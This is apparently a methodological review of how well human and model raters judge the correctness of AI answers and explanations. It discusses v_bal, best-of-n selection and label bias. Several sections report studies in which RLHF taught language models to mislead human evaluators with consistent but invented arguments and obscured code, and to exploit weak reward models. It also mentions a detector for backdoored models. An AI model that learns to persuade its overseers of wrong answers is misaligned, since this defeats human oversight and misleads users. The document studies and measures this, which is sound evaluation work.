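### Students and model raters

To check whether models can stand in for human raters, Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to 40 problems from MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Each student judged eight answers without explanations and eight others with them, alternating between the two. Their accuracy was 0.836 without explanations and 0.809 with them. Because half of the answers were correct, J is twice the accuracy minus one, or about 0.67 without explanations and 0.62 with them.

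The explanations gave no visible benefit, but the study is too small to show that they did harm. If we treat the verdicts as independent, we get a rough 95% interval of −0.12 to 0.06 for the change in accuracy. The students were also unusually capable raters. They had to pass a test of judging mathematical answers to take part, and their pay depended on their accuracy. People who can't work out such problems might benefit more from the explanations or be misled more by them.

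Three models judged the same 40 answers: GPT-4.1-mini, Claude-Haiku-4.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. They did so with and without explanations, and either gave a verdict immediately or reasoned first. The next table compares their average agreement with the students, measured by Cohen's kappa, with the kappa we would expect from accuracy alone:

| Models' setting | Accuracy of models | Accuracy of students | Kappa | Expected kappa (arithmetic) |
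|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only, immediate verdict | 0.550 | 0.836 | 0.065 | 0.067 |
| Answer only, reasoning first | 0.850 | 0.836 | 0.481 | 0.470 |
| With explanation, immediate verdict | 0.848 | 0.809 | 0.501 | 0.430 |
| With explanation, reasoning first | 0.908 | 0.809 | 0.488 | 0.504 |

If half of the answers are correct and two raters make unrelated mistakes, their kappa is (2a − 1)(2b − 1), where a and b are their accuracies and each rater is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers. The observed kappas are close to what this formula gives. A kappa of about 0.5 therefore shows that the models were roughly as accurate as the students, but it is little evidence that the same explanations misled both, which must be true for models to be a good substitute for people in this measure.

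Zhu and colleagues chose the settings with the highest kappa. Models reason for up to 256 tokens about the answer alone before giving their first verdict, but give their verdict immediately when they also see the explanation. The researchers based this choice partly on the near-zero kappa for immediate answer-only verdicts, which is largely a result of how they selected the sample. They used such verdicts to select the 40 answers, taking ten from each cell, so about half of these verdicts had to be wrong.

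The choice also affects how much the explanation seems to add. Without reasoning in either condition, the explanation raises the models' accuracy by 0.30, though the selection of the sample inflates this figure. With reasoning in both, it raises accuracy by 0.06. In the mixed pairing that Zhu and colleagues adopted, accuracy is 0.850 with reasoning but no explanation and 0.848 with the explanation but no reasoning, so the explanation helps the rater about as much as 256 tokens of its own reasoning.

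Zhu and colleagues argue that the two settings can count as one rater deliberating to different degrees, and that the difference between them isolates what the explanation contributes. But the rater gains the explanation and loses its own reasoning at the same time, so a fall in accuracy could mean either that the explanation is misleading or that the rater needed its own reasoning.

### More accurate models, lower scores

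With these settings, Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on two mathematics benchmarks and three sets of factual questions, taking 200 questions from each. More accurate models tended to have a lower v_bal. There were exceptions, such as Llama4-Maverick, which had the highest v_bal on MATH500 with an accuracy of 90%. The losses were concentrated on incorrect answers, as the results for MMLU show:

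| Model | Accuracy | v_bal | Incorrect answers judged correctly | Correct answers judged correctly | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 56% | 0.654 | 66% | 65% | 0.80 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62% | 0.629 | 49% | 77% | 0.71 |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 63% | 0.648 | 58% | 72% | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 | 71% | 0.639 | 50% | 78% | 0.76 |
| Grok-4 | 72% | 0.539 | 14% | 94% | 0.48 |
| Llama4-Maverick | 77% | 0.590 | 26% | 92% | 0.76 |
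| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 0.563 | 16% | 96% | 0.81 |

The last three columns are calculated from the published results. Those results don't include cell sizes, so each percentage is an unweighted average of two cells and d′ is only approximate.

Raters were more inclined to accept DeepSeek-V3's answers than OLMo2-7B's, so they caught far fewer of its mistakes but recognised far more of its correct answers. Measured by d′, they separated correct from incorrect answers about equally well for six of the seven models, all except Grok-4. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the same test, d′ was no lower for the more accurate models either. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, d′ was lower for all the more accurate models except Qwen3.

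On mathematics, the fall is larger but depends on very few incorrect answers. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, d′ was 1.93 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.96 for Qwen3 (arithmetic). Qwen3 answered 97.8% of these problems correctly, which leaves about four incorrect answers out of 200. Those four determine half of its v_bal, so a single faulty gold label among them would change it a lot.

The results support the warning that raters accept more of the incorrect answers from accurate models, which is serious for anyone who relies on the raters' verdicts. They are weaker evidence that the explanations themselves became less informative, because accurate models make mistakes on different, usually harder questions, and Zhu and colleagues did not compare the same explanations across models. Zhu and colleagues do suspect that preference training makes errors harder to see.

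They also tested two ways of rewriting explanations while keeping the answer. Comparing a solution with alternatives and pointing out disagreements raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08 on mathematics. Having a stronger model check each claim and note the errors raised it by 0.03 to 0.09 on factual questions.

### What would a useless explanation score?

Zhu and colleagues describe a v_bal of 0.5 as random-level verification. An explanation that adds nothing scores 0.5 only if the rater always repeats the first verdict. The argument below is ours and does not appear in the paper or its appendices.

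Suppose a rater judges 80% of correct answers and 80% of incorrect answers rightly, with or without the explanation, and that the two verdicts on each answer are independent. The second verdict is then right 80% of the time, whether the first was right or wrong. All four cells are at 0.8, so v_bal is 0.8, even though the explanation had no effect on the rater's accuracy.

The next table applies this to 100 answers, of which the rater first judges 20 wrongly and 80 rightly (arithmetic):

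| Rater and explanation | Right the second time, of the 20 | Right the second time, of the 80 | Accuracy with explanation | v_bal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent verdicts, useless explanation | 16 | 64 | 80% | 0.80 |
| Partly consistent verdicts, useless explanation | 8 | 72 | 80% | 0.65 |
| Fully consistent verdicts, useless explanation | 0 | 80 | 80% | 0.50 |
| Fully consistent verdicts, helpful explanation | 6 | 80 | 86% | 0.65 |

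The helpful explanation in the last row corrects six mistakes and introduces none. Its v_bal is the same as that of a useless explanation whose rater changes eight verdicts in each direction, and lower than that of a useless explanation whose rater gives independent verdicts. This happens because v_bal gives the 20 answers as much weight as the 80. Random changes correct the verdicts on a large share of the 20 and make them wrong on only a small share of the 80, so the average rises.

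Zhu and colleagues set the models' temperature to 0, which removes nearly all randomness between answers to the same prompt. But each model's two verdicts come from different prompts, one with reasoning and one without, and may go wrong for unrelated reasons. The published results suggest that the link between the verdicts varies a great deal. For incorrect answers by Llama3.1-8B on GSM8K, raters with the explanation were right 76% of the time when their first verdict was right and 60% when it was wrong. For Tulu3.1-8B on MMLU, the figures were 84% and 32%. An explanation that added nothing would score differently on the two benchmarks, so part of the difference between v_bal values of 0.80 and 0.65 may be unrelated to the explanations.

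### A second answer-only verdict

We can fix this by collecting a second answer-only verdict and calculating v_bal from it as if it were the verdict with the explanation. This gives the score that a useless explanation would get from the same rater on the same answers. Subtracting that score from the ordinary v_bal leaves 0 in the first three rows of the table and 0.15 in the last, which is the order we want.

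The second answer-only verdict has to use the same settings as the verdict with the explanation, so that the two differ only in the explanation. In the design of Zhu and colleagues, this would be an immediate verdict, which takes one short extra request per answer. But models judge mathematics poorly without reasoning, so an explanation could get credit for steps the rater could have worked out itself. Letting the model reason before all three verdicts would avoid this. The temperature then has to be above 0, or the second answer-only verdict will be identical to the first.

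With human raters, three randomly assigned groups can provide the three verdicts. The first group judges the answers alone, and its verdicts determine the cells. The second also judges the answers alone and serves as the control, while the third sees the explanations. Because each rater gives only one verdict on an answer, the cells show which answers people tend to misjudge, but no longer show whether an explanation changed anyone's mind.

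To measure only how much discrimination the explanation adds, a researcher can skip the cells and subtract J without the explanation from J with it, since random changes of mind don't systematically favour either condition. The cells are useful when an explanation corrects some verdicts and spoils others, because J may then hardly change. But if 40% of the initially wrong verdicts are right once raters see the explanation, this shows that the explanation helped only if clearly fewer would have been right after a second look at the answer alone.

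## Why does the link weaken when ratings are used to pick or train answers?

The acceptance rates and AUCs discussed so far describe answers as a model normally writes them. Best-of-n selection and training both favour highly rated answers, so whatever raises ratings, including unusually persuasive errors, becomes more common among the answers people see. Such errors barely affect a measurement on ordinary answers while they are rare, but a search for the highest rating will find them.

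### Rare errors with top ratings

Suppose half of a model's answers to every question are correct (the figures in this example are invented or calculated). A rater gives the top rating to 1% of correct answers and 2% of incorrect ones, perhaps because a certain kind of made-up quotation is very convincing. Below the top rating, the rater does well, and a random correct answer gets a higher rating than a random incorrect one in 80% of pairs.

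Both answers are below the top rating in 0.99 × 0.98 = 97.02% of all pairs, and the correct answer is rated higher in 80% of these. It is also rated higher in the 0.98% of pairs where only the correct answer has the top rating. Half credit for ties at the top adds another 0.01%. The AUC is therefore 0.776 + 0.0098 + 0.0001, or about 0.79. Without the top ratings it would be 0.80, so the rater's weakness lowers the AUC by little more than 0.01.

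This weakness matters far more in best-of-n selection. Since 1.5% of all answers have the top rating, the chance that at least one of n candidates has it is 1 − 0.985ⁿ. Only a third of top-rated answers are correct.

| Candidates per question | Picks with the top rating | Picks that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 3% | 64% |
| 10 | 14% | 80% |
| 100 | 78% | 47% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 33% |

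For 10 and 100 candidates, the last column assumes that ratings below the top follow two normal curves of equal width. The best-of-100 result hardly depends on this assumption, because it would be at most 48% even if every pick without the top rating were correct.

Picking the highest-rated of ten candidates raises accuracy from 50% to 80%, but picking from a hundred does slightly worse than choosing at random. With a hundred candidates, only the very highest ratings affect which answer is picked, and the rater gives those to incorrect answers twice as often as to correct ones.

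Among the best-of-100 picks, 98% of the incorrect answers have the top rating, compared with 55% of the correct ones. The AUC among these picks is about 0.28, so answers with higher ratings are more likely to be wrong.

An ordinary test would probably miss the problem. Among 300 labelled answers, we would expect three incorrect answers and one or two correct ones to get the top rating, which is too few to tell which kind gets it more often. But best-of-1,000 selection picks from more than three times as many answers for each question.

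### Some weakening is normal

Ratings would separate correct from incorrect picks less well even if the rater had no such weakness. If we remove the top ratings from the example, the AUC on ordinary answers is 0.80 and about 87% of best-of-10 picks are correct, but the AUC among these picks is about 0.69 (calculated with the same normal curves). The picks all have high ratings, and the small differences between them contain less information. Statisticians call this range restriction.

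A lower AUC among selected answers therefore doesn't prove that selection has failed. The share of correct picks is a better guide, because it keeps rising with n if the rater is sound and eventually falls if persuasive wrong answers replace correct ones among the picks. The AUC among picks matters when the same ratings will be used again, for example to decide which of the selected answers to send to an expert.

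### Selection and training

Selection can only choose from answers the model already writes. If one answer in 10,000 contains a certain persuasive error, best-of-100 selection will encounter that error on about 1% of questions. Training a model on high ratings for this error will make the error more common, and the model may start making it on questions it used to answer correctly. In the example above, a third of the selected answers are still correct even with a very large number of candidates. Training has no such lower limit on accuracy, since persuasive errors may be easier to produce than correct answers with the top rating.

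Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for this kind of training. They train a reward model to predict which answers people will rate highly, then adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores. The reward model can learn raters' weaknesses and add its own.

Overoptimisation is pushing a model so far towards high scores that its answers get worse. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied it by using a large reward model in place of human judgement and training smaller ones to imitate it. As they selected or trained more strongly for answers that a small model scored highly, the large model's scores for those answers first rose and then fell. The large model predicted preferences, so the experiment did not measure correctness.

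*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n selection but can do worse in RLHF than a less accurate one. Selection uses only the order of the scores, while training also depends on how far apart they are. If a reward model ranks all answers correctly but gives them almost the same score, the language model learns very slowly. The best-of-n result requires a perfect ranking, so it offers no guarantee for a rater with an AUC of 0.79.

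*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports a similar difference. Accuracy on the benchmark strongly predicted how well a reward model worked in best-of-n selection. For RLHF, high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient, because the outcome also depended on training details. So a test on fixed answers is a reasonable way to shortlist raters for selection. But the same AUC can go with a large gain at best-of-10 and a loss at best-of-100, as the invented example illustrates.

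Training can also push so many answers to the top of the scale that the ratings stop being useful. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's responses received the highest of five ratings after RLHF, a 48% increase. On one benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and true but misleading statements. These results concern misleading language rather than correctness, so they do not show how training changed the ratings' ability to separate correct from incorrect answers.

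### Human verdicts before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after the model went through this kind of training. They used 250 questions from each of two datasets. The QuALITY questions are about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The researchers gave each question only two possible answers, and the model chose one and argued for it. The APPS questions are programming problems, for which the model wrote a program without a separate explanation, so only the QuALITY results are about explanations.

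The 35 evaluators for QuALITY were experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes per question. For APPS, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators never saw the same question twice and did not know which version of the model produced an answer.

For QuALITY, the researchers trained one model with a task-specific reward model, based on people's judgements of arguments about such questions, and another with a general reward model, based on preferences from Chatbot Arena. For APPS, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the evaluators, who typically wrote only two or three simple tests.

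| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False acceptance rate after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Wrong verdicts before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong verdicts after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Change in overall acceptance (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. After RLHF with the task-specific reward, people's verdicts were wrong more than half the time.

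Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Without this restriction, a model that had learned to answer the easy questions would have been left with errors on harder ones, and people might have accepted more of these errors even if the arguments were no more persuasive. On QuALITY, each question had only two options, so both versions of the model must have chosen the same wrong answer and only the argument differed. On APPS, the two wrong programs could contain different errors.

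The restriction leaves about 100 questions per setting. Wen and colleagues sampled 200 questions on which both versions were right or both were wrong, balanced between the two, and then added 50 on which only one was right. If each answer received one verdict, a rough 95% interval calculated for this report puts the rise in false acceptance on APPS between 5 and 32 percentage points.

### Did people only become more lenient?

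Wen and colleagues do not report true acceptance rates, although the sample included about 100 questions that both versions answered correctly. A rise in false acceptance could mean that people simply accepted more answers of both kinds. We can check this with the overall acceptance rate and the share of wrong verdicts. If p is the base rate, then:

acceptance − wrong verdicts = p × (2 × true acceptance rate − 1)

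acceptance + wrong verdicts = p + 2 × (1 − p) × false acceptance rate

If p stays the same, the changes on the left give the changes in both acceptance rates. The base rate was about 50% for QuALITY and 35% for APPS, according to *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll. The results are approximate because correctness did change slightly (arithmetic, in percentage points, except for J):

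| | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | −10 | +22 | −0.31 |
| QuALITY, general reward | +2 | +17 | −0.15 |
| APPS | 0 | +22 | −0.22 |

Discrimination seems to have fallen in all three settings. Nearly all of the increase in acceptance was for incorrect answers, and in one setting people also accepted fewer correct ones. Greater leniency would have raised acceptance of both. These false acceptance rates cover all incorrect answers, so they differ somewhat from the published ones, but the increases are similar in size.

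Several checks make it less likely that a few gullible or careless evaluators caused the result. Depending on the setting, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more errors after RLHF. On QuALITY, they used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF. On APPS, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The evaluators' stated confidence is less reliable. They chose among 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as acceptance. On APPS, evaluators who claimed to be certain earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong. At the next level of confidence, they earned $4 or $2, and an "unsure" response always earned $2. Someone with no idea whether a program worked could therefore expect $5 from claiming certainty, $3 from the next level and $2 from admitting uncertainty. Wen and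 colleagues wanted to discourage people from choosing 50%, and they warn against treating these numbers as probabilities. An AUC based on them would be hard to interpret. On QuALITY, the bonus depended only on whether the verdict was right.

### What made the errors persuasive?

The QuALITY model invented evidence both before and after training, but it did so more convincingly after. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other, which was easy to notice. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their logical errors were subtler.

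The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the evaluators had to rely more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. It still got the better verdict after passing every test the evaluator tried, while the untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test.

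Wen and colleagues also rewarded models for true correctness during training, to find out whether the imperfect rewards were responsible. They tested these models on 160 of the 250 questions. More answers were correct, and false acceptance rose much less than with the imperfect rewards, which suggests the problem came from what the training rewarded. On APPS, people's confidence also matched the facts better. But on QuALITY, people often found the explanations unconvincing and said they were unsure, because the training had rewarded only the answer. A model can therefore become more accurate without its correct answers becoming easier to recognise.

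Wen and colleagues also tested a classifier that uses a model's internal state to detect flawed programs. It had worked almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.993) on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs in response to a certain trigger, but it did little better than chance on the programs from RLHF. This is a further reason not to rely on planted errors when testing raters.

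### Does ordinary RLHF have this effect?

Wen and colleagues describe their training as standard RLHF, but Chandna and colleagues examined the code and dispute this. On QuALITY, the reward models received the question, the options and the argument, but not the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The language model received only the beginning of each passage during training. GPT-4o classified this part as insufficient for finding the answer to 86% to 88% of the questions. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model ended up giving the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

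They then gave both models the full passage, replaced the language model with a newer one that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. To see how much the missing text mattered, they kept the other changes but shortened the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but it does not fully explain why its accuracy declined in the original setup.

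The original researchers responded that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because people with little time can't check a long passage either. Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper doesn't mention these restrictions. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but think the reported effects are probably much too large.

Chandna and colleagues' criticism is convincing about QuALITY and the word "standard", because a developer would not normally train a model to answer questions about text that it can't see. But they tested only the general reward and did not repeat the human evaluation. Their corrected model still answered 28% of the questions incorrectly, and we don't know how often people would have accepted those answers. For APPS, they point out that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that the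 limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but they did not retrain the model.

The human results still show that people can become much worse at judging answers when training rewards persuasiveness and the model has little chance of being right. The size of this effect in a well-designed RLHF system is still unknown.

### Preference training in Tulu and OLMo

Zhu and colleagues compared several stages in the training of Tulu3.1-8B, a small open model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In the preference optimisation that follows, it is trained on pairs of responses to favour the one that people or other models prefer. On GSM8K, the researchers looked at incorrect answers that the model raters had accepted before seeing an explanation. With the explanation, raters recognised 71.7% of these errors from the model after supervised fine-tuning,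 but only 60.2% after preference optimisation. They recognised 65.6% from the final version.

The 11.5-point drop after preference optimisation fits the researchers' suspicion that such training hides errors, but it is smaller than the variation between results for what appears to be the same final model. Elsewhere in the paper, this model scores 50.6% on the same measure in one table and 42.4% in another. The model also improved from 66% to 82% correct between the two stages, so its errors after preference optimisation were probably on harder questions. Unlike Wen and colleagues, the researchers did not restrict the comparison to questions the model got wrong both times.

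The complete results suggest that preference optimisation made raters more lenient more than it made them worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The results cover Tulu and another open model, OLMo2-7B, on four benchmarks, with two groups of incorrect answers and two groups of correct ones for each model and benchmark. After preference optimisation, raters caught fewer errors in 14 of the 16 groups of incorrect answers, but they also accepted more answers in 14 of the 16 groups of correct ones. The balanced score v_bal, which averages the raters' accuracy over the four groups, fell on GSM8K for both models and rose in the other six comparisons. So readers may well miss more errors after this training, even if the ratings separate correct from incorrect answers as well as before.

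In a small test of selection in the same paper, the researchers chose one of five answers by criteria such as length or the model's own estimate that the answer was correct, and had Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judge the chosen answers. On competition mathematics, choosing by the model's own estimate raised the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B from 43% to 47% but lowered v_bal by 0.05. For Tulu, accuracy rose by almost 9 points and v_bal hardly changed. No criterion improved v_bal consistently. The selection was mild and did not use the judge's own ratings, so the test does not show what happens when a judge chooses the answers it rates highest.

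### Measuring again on selected or trained answers

Anyone who uses ratings to select or train answers needs to measure discrimination again on the answers that result. For best-of-n, this can be fairly cheap:

1. Generate as many candidates per question as the largest n of interest, for example 64, and rate all of them.
2. Find the answer that the rater would pick from one candidate, from the first 4, from the first 16 and from all 64.
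3. Get gold labels for these picks, which means at most four labels per question.
4. For each n, report the share of correct picks, the share with the top rating, and the discrimination among the picks.

If the share of correct picks stops rising while the ratings keep rising, a larger n is probably useless or harmful. The test has to include the n that people will use. In the invented example, tests with 2 and 10 candidates would both have been encouraging, but neither would have predicted the result with 100.

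The equivalent for training is to test several versions of the model saved along the way. Evaluators can compare false acceptance on questions that both the earlier and later versions get wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, and should compare true acceptance on questions that both get right. They also need results for all questions, because users will see the new errors as well as the old ones.

A second rater whose ratings play no part in the selection or training also helps. If only the original rater's scores go up, the model has probably learned something specific to that rater. If both raters' scores go up, the answers may have improved, or the raters may share a weakness. The evaluators in the QuALITY study had no part in the training but still accepted more wrong answers from the trained models.

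## Which answers need gold labels, and what makes the labels trustworthy?

A careful gold label usually takes far more work to produce than a rating, so researchers label only some of the answers or reuse labels made for another purpose. Either choice can change the measured discrimination even if the raters behave the same.

### Ratings for correct answers only

Some studies have gold labels for their answers but collect ratings only for the correct ones. If raters accept 80% of the correct answers and never see an incorrect one, J could be anywhere from −0.20 to 0.80.

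Several evaluations have this gap because they collected ratings only for explanations of correct answers. *e-ViL* (Kayser et al., 2021) compared models that answer questions about images and explain their answers. For each model and dataset, crowdworkers judged whether the explanations justified the answers to 300 questions the model had answered correctly. *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts* (Marasović, Beltagy et al., 2021) did the same for text, with 360 correctly answered items per evaluation. GPT-3's explanations scored 51 out of 100 on average, compared with 76 for explanations written by people. We can't tell whether GPT-3's explanations of wrong answers would have scored much lower or about the same. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (2023), seven evaluators rated explanations of 280 correct model answers.

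Leaving out wrong answers is defensible if the only question is how well a model explains what it gets right. *Decision Information Meets Large Language Models* (2025), which had experts and a model rate explanations of changes to planning software, argues that explaining failures "offers no meaningful insights". But people who rely on the software also see the failures and don't know which answers are wrong. Leaving out wrong answers also makes systems harder to compare. With GPT-4-Turbo and no worked example in the prompt, the paper's new system was right on 88% of the queries and an older one on 30%, so the remaining explanations would come from different sets of queries.

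As a simplification, Kayser and colleagues treat every explanation of a wrong answer as false and give it 0 in their overall score. Marasović and colleagues also give these explanations 0, in an automatic score for similarity to a human-written explanation. Both scores would separate correct from incorrect answers nearly perfectly, but only because explanations of wrong answers were set to 0.

Wrong answers can have plausible explanations. In *ZARA*, Chen, Yen and colleagues (2023) give the example of a question whose answer is "bed". The model chose "couch" and explained that a couch is an object made for humans to relax in. They used the same four tasks as Marasović and colleagues, but had people judge the plausibility of explanations for 350 randomly chosen predictions per task, whether correct or not. On all four tasks, answers with plausible explanations were much more likely to be correct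 than the others. This sample is suitable for measuring discrimination, but the published comparison gives the share of correct answers among those with plausible explanations and those with implausible ones, which also depends on the base rate.

Adding wrong answers to the two earlier designs would not have been enough. Their crowdworkers first had to answer the question themselves, and the researchers discarded or blocked ratings from those who got it wrong, except on one of the text tasks. This is a sensible check on attention, but the remaining raters already know the right answer, so they would recognise most wrong ones without help from the explanation.

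Sometimes we can recover the missing half from published averages. *Uni-NLX* (2023) reports "filtered" scores, for explanations of correct answers only, and "unfiltered" scores for all explanations. These are automatic comparisons with reference texts, but the same calculation works for ratings:

average for all = base rate × average for correct + (1 − base rate) × average for incorrect

In an invented example, 80% of the answers are correct, and the average explanation score is 5.0 for correct answers (filtered) and 4.8 for all answers (unfiltered). Explanations of incorrect answers must then average (4.8 − 0.8 × 5.0) / 0.2 = 4.0. This calculation works only if those explanations received real scores and not automatic zeros.

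### Checking mainly the accepted answers

In practice, labels often come from ordinary work. An editor checks the answers that a rater has accepted, because those are the ones about to be published, and looks at few of the rejected ones. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the rater accepts 80% of the correct and 50% of the incorrect ones. The editor checks every accepted answer and a random 10% of the rejected ones (arithmetic):

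| | All answers | Checked answers | Checked answers, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 560 | 560 | 560 |
| Correct but rejected | 140 | 14 | 140 |
| Incorrect but accepted | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Incorrect and rejected | 150 | 15 | 150 |
| True acceptance rate | 80% | 97.6% | 80% |
| False acceptance rate | 50% | 90.9% | 50% |
| J | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

Because most rejected answers are missing from the checked sample, the rater seems to accept nearly everything. Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises when patients with a positive screening result are more likely to get the definitive test. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, describes how the test usually seems to detect more of the sick patients and clear fewer of the healthy ones than it really does. Similarly, a rater's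 measured acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers are both too high.

Selective checking can make J look higher or lower than it is. A strict rater who accepts 20% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones has a J of 0.15, but the same pattern of checking would give an estimate of 0.37. If the editor instead checks all the rejected answers and 10% of the accepted ones, the estimate for the rater in the table is 0.19, when the true J is 0.30.

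The share of accepted answers that are correct and the share of rejected answers that are correct don't have this problem. In the example, 79% of accepted answers and 48% of rejected answers are correct, both among the checked answers and overall. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that this holds if the decision to check depends only on the test result. An editor who wants to know how far to trust an accepted answer can therefore use the checked sample as it is.

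To get J, we weight each label by the inverse of the answer's chance of being checked. Each rejected answer had a one in ten chance of being checked, so each checked one counts ten times, as in the last column. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed an equivalent correction in 1983, which assumes that unchecked answers with a given rating are correct as often as checked ones. Since 14 of the 29 checked rejected answers are correct, we expect 126 of the 261 unchecked ones to be correct, which brings the total to 140. For a graded rating, we use the same weights to compute the AUC, weighting each pair of a correct and an incorrect answer by the product of their two weights.

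The correction fails if the editor picks rejected answers that look wrong. Suppose that 24 of the 29 are incorrect for this reason. The weighted counts are then 50 correct and 240 incorrect rejections, which gives a J of 0.53. If the choice depends on something recorded, such as the length of the answer, we can calculate separate weights for each combination of rating and length. Corrections of this kind were first used in medicine, where the recorded information includes scans and clinical findings. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* applies the method to breast cancer. Arifin and Yusof (2025) develop newer versions in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, but these also assume that recorded information accounts for which cases get checked. No such method can correct for a hunch that nobody wrote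 down, so it is much safer to choose the answers with a random number generator.

The correction is also unreliable when it is based on few answers. If the 29 had by chance included 10 correct answers instead of 14, the corrected J would be 0.41 (arithmetic). The simulation study found the standard medical corrections inadequate when researchers had identified few sick patients who tested negative. Those patients correspond to correct answers that the rater rejected. The correction weights the labeled rejected answers, so it cannot be computed if there are none.

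The same bias arises when people use a model's own confidence to decide which answers to check. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) sort answers into groups by confidence, check a random sample from each group and weight the results by group size. The confidence doesn't have to be calibrated, because it only sorts the answers. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of a set of exam questions correctly, and the method estimated this accuracy with almost no bias across 5,000 simulated audits.

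They also calculate what can be concluded from the labels without assuming anything about the unchecked answers. We can do the same for J. In the example, J could be anywhere from −0.24, if all 261 unchecked rejected answers were correct, to 0.62, if all were incorrect. We have reason to prefer 0.30 to the other values in this range only if the answers to check were chosen at random.

### Three kinds of independence

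If a label depends on the rating or on the explanation being rated, the rating will seem to predict correctness better than it does. Labels must meet three conditions to be independent of both.

The labeller, the person or system that produces the gold label, should not see the rating. Someone who knows that an expert was 95% sure of an answer will probably search less hard for a mistake. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a procedure that guards against this. Models flagged possibly faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The engineers had to form a judgement from the task, its tests and the reference solution before they could use the models' analysis. They found 34% of all tasks in the benchmark broken, while the models, with a researcher making the final decision, found 27%. If the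 engineers had read the analysis first, the two counts might have been closer, and OpenAI would have had less reason to think that the models missed some faults. However, the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, which may have led them to expect faults, and including some unflagged tasks would have shown whether it did.

Labels can also depend on the rating indirectly. Researchers often recheck a label only when it contradicts the rating, because a mistake seems most likely there. Suppose that 70% of answers are correct, 10% of labels are wrong at random, and a rater with a J of 0 accepts 60% of all answers. Rechecking every disagreement removes the label errors that count against the rater but leaves those that favour it, so the measured J rises from 0 to 0.11. Rechecking the same share of agreements as disagreements would prevent this.

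The explanation should not persuade the labeller either. A labeller who reads the model's argument that 221 is prime and finds no false statement in it may mark the answer correct, for the same reason that the rater gave it a high score. A labeller who sees only the number and factorises it can't make this mistake. In the study by Wen and colleagues, people accepted more of the model's answers after training, although its accuracy had barely improved. With these verdicts as gold labels, the model would have appeared to become more accurate.

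Labellers should judge the answer without seeing the explanation where possible. If they need the explanation to check the answer, as with a long proof, they should have more time, knowledge or tools than the raters. Agreement between two labellers who read the same explanation is weak evidence that the label is correct, because the explanation may have misled both.

Finally, nobody should have used the labels to train or tune the model or the rater. A rater trained on the answer key can recognise correct answers from memory, but it will discriminate less well on new questions. A model that has memorised an answer can attach an explanation that played no part in producing it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from an earlier set of programming problems, in which GPT-5.2 solved 31 that the researchers had considered almost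 impossible to solve from their descriptions. One of them required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. In a separate test, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reproduced details of the reference solutions or problem texts.

Training on a faulty answer key is worse, because the model and the rater can then learn the same wrong answer, which will be marked correct. Steyvers and colleagues chose a cut-off using the same labels they later used to measure discrimination, which is a milder breach of independence.

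### What errors in the labels do

Even independent labels contain mistakes. If the mistakes are unrelated to the ratings, J shrinks by a factor that depends only on how pure the two labelled groups are:

measured J = true J × (share of "correct" labels that are right + share of "incorrect" labels that are right − 1)

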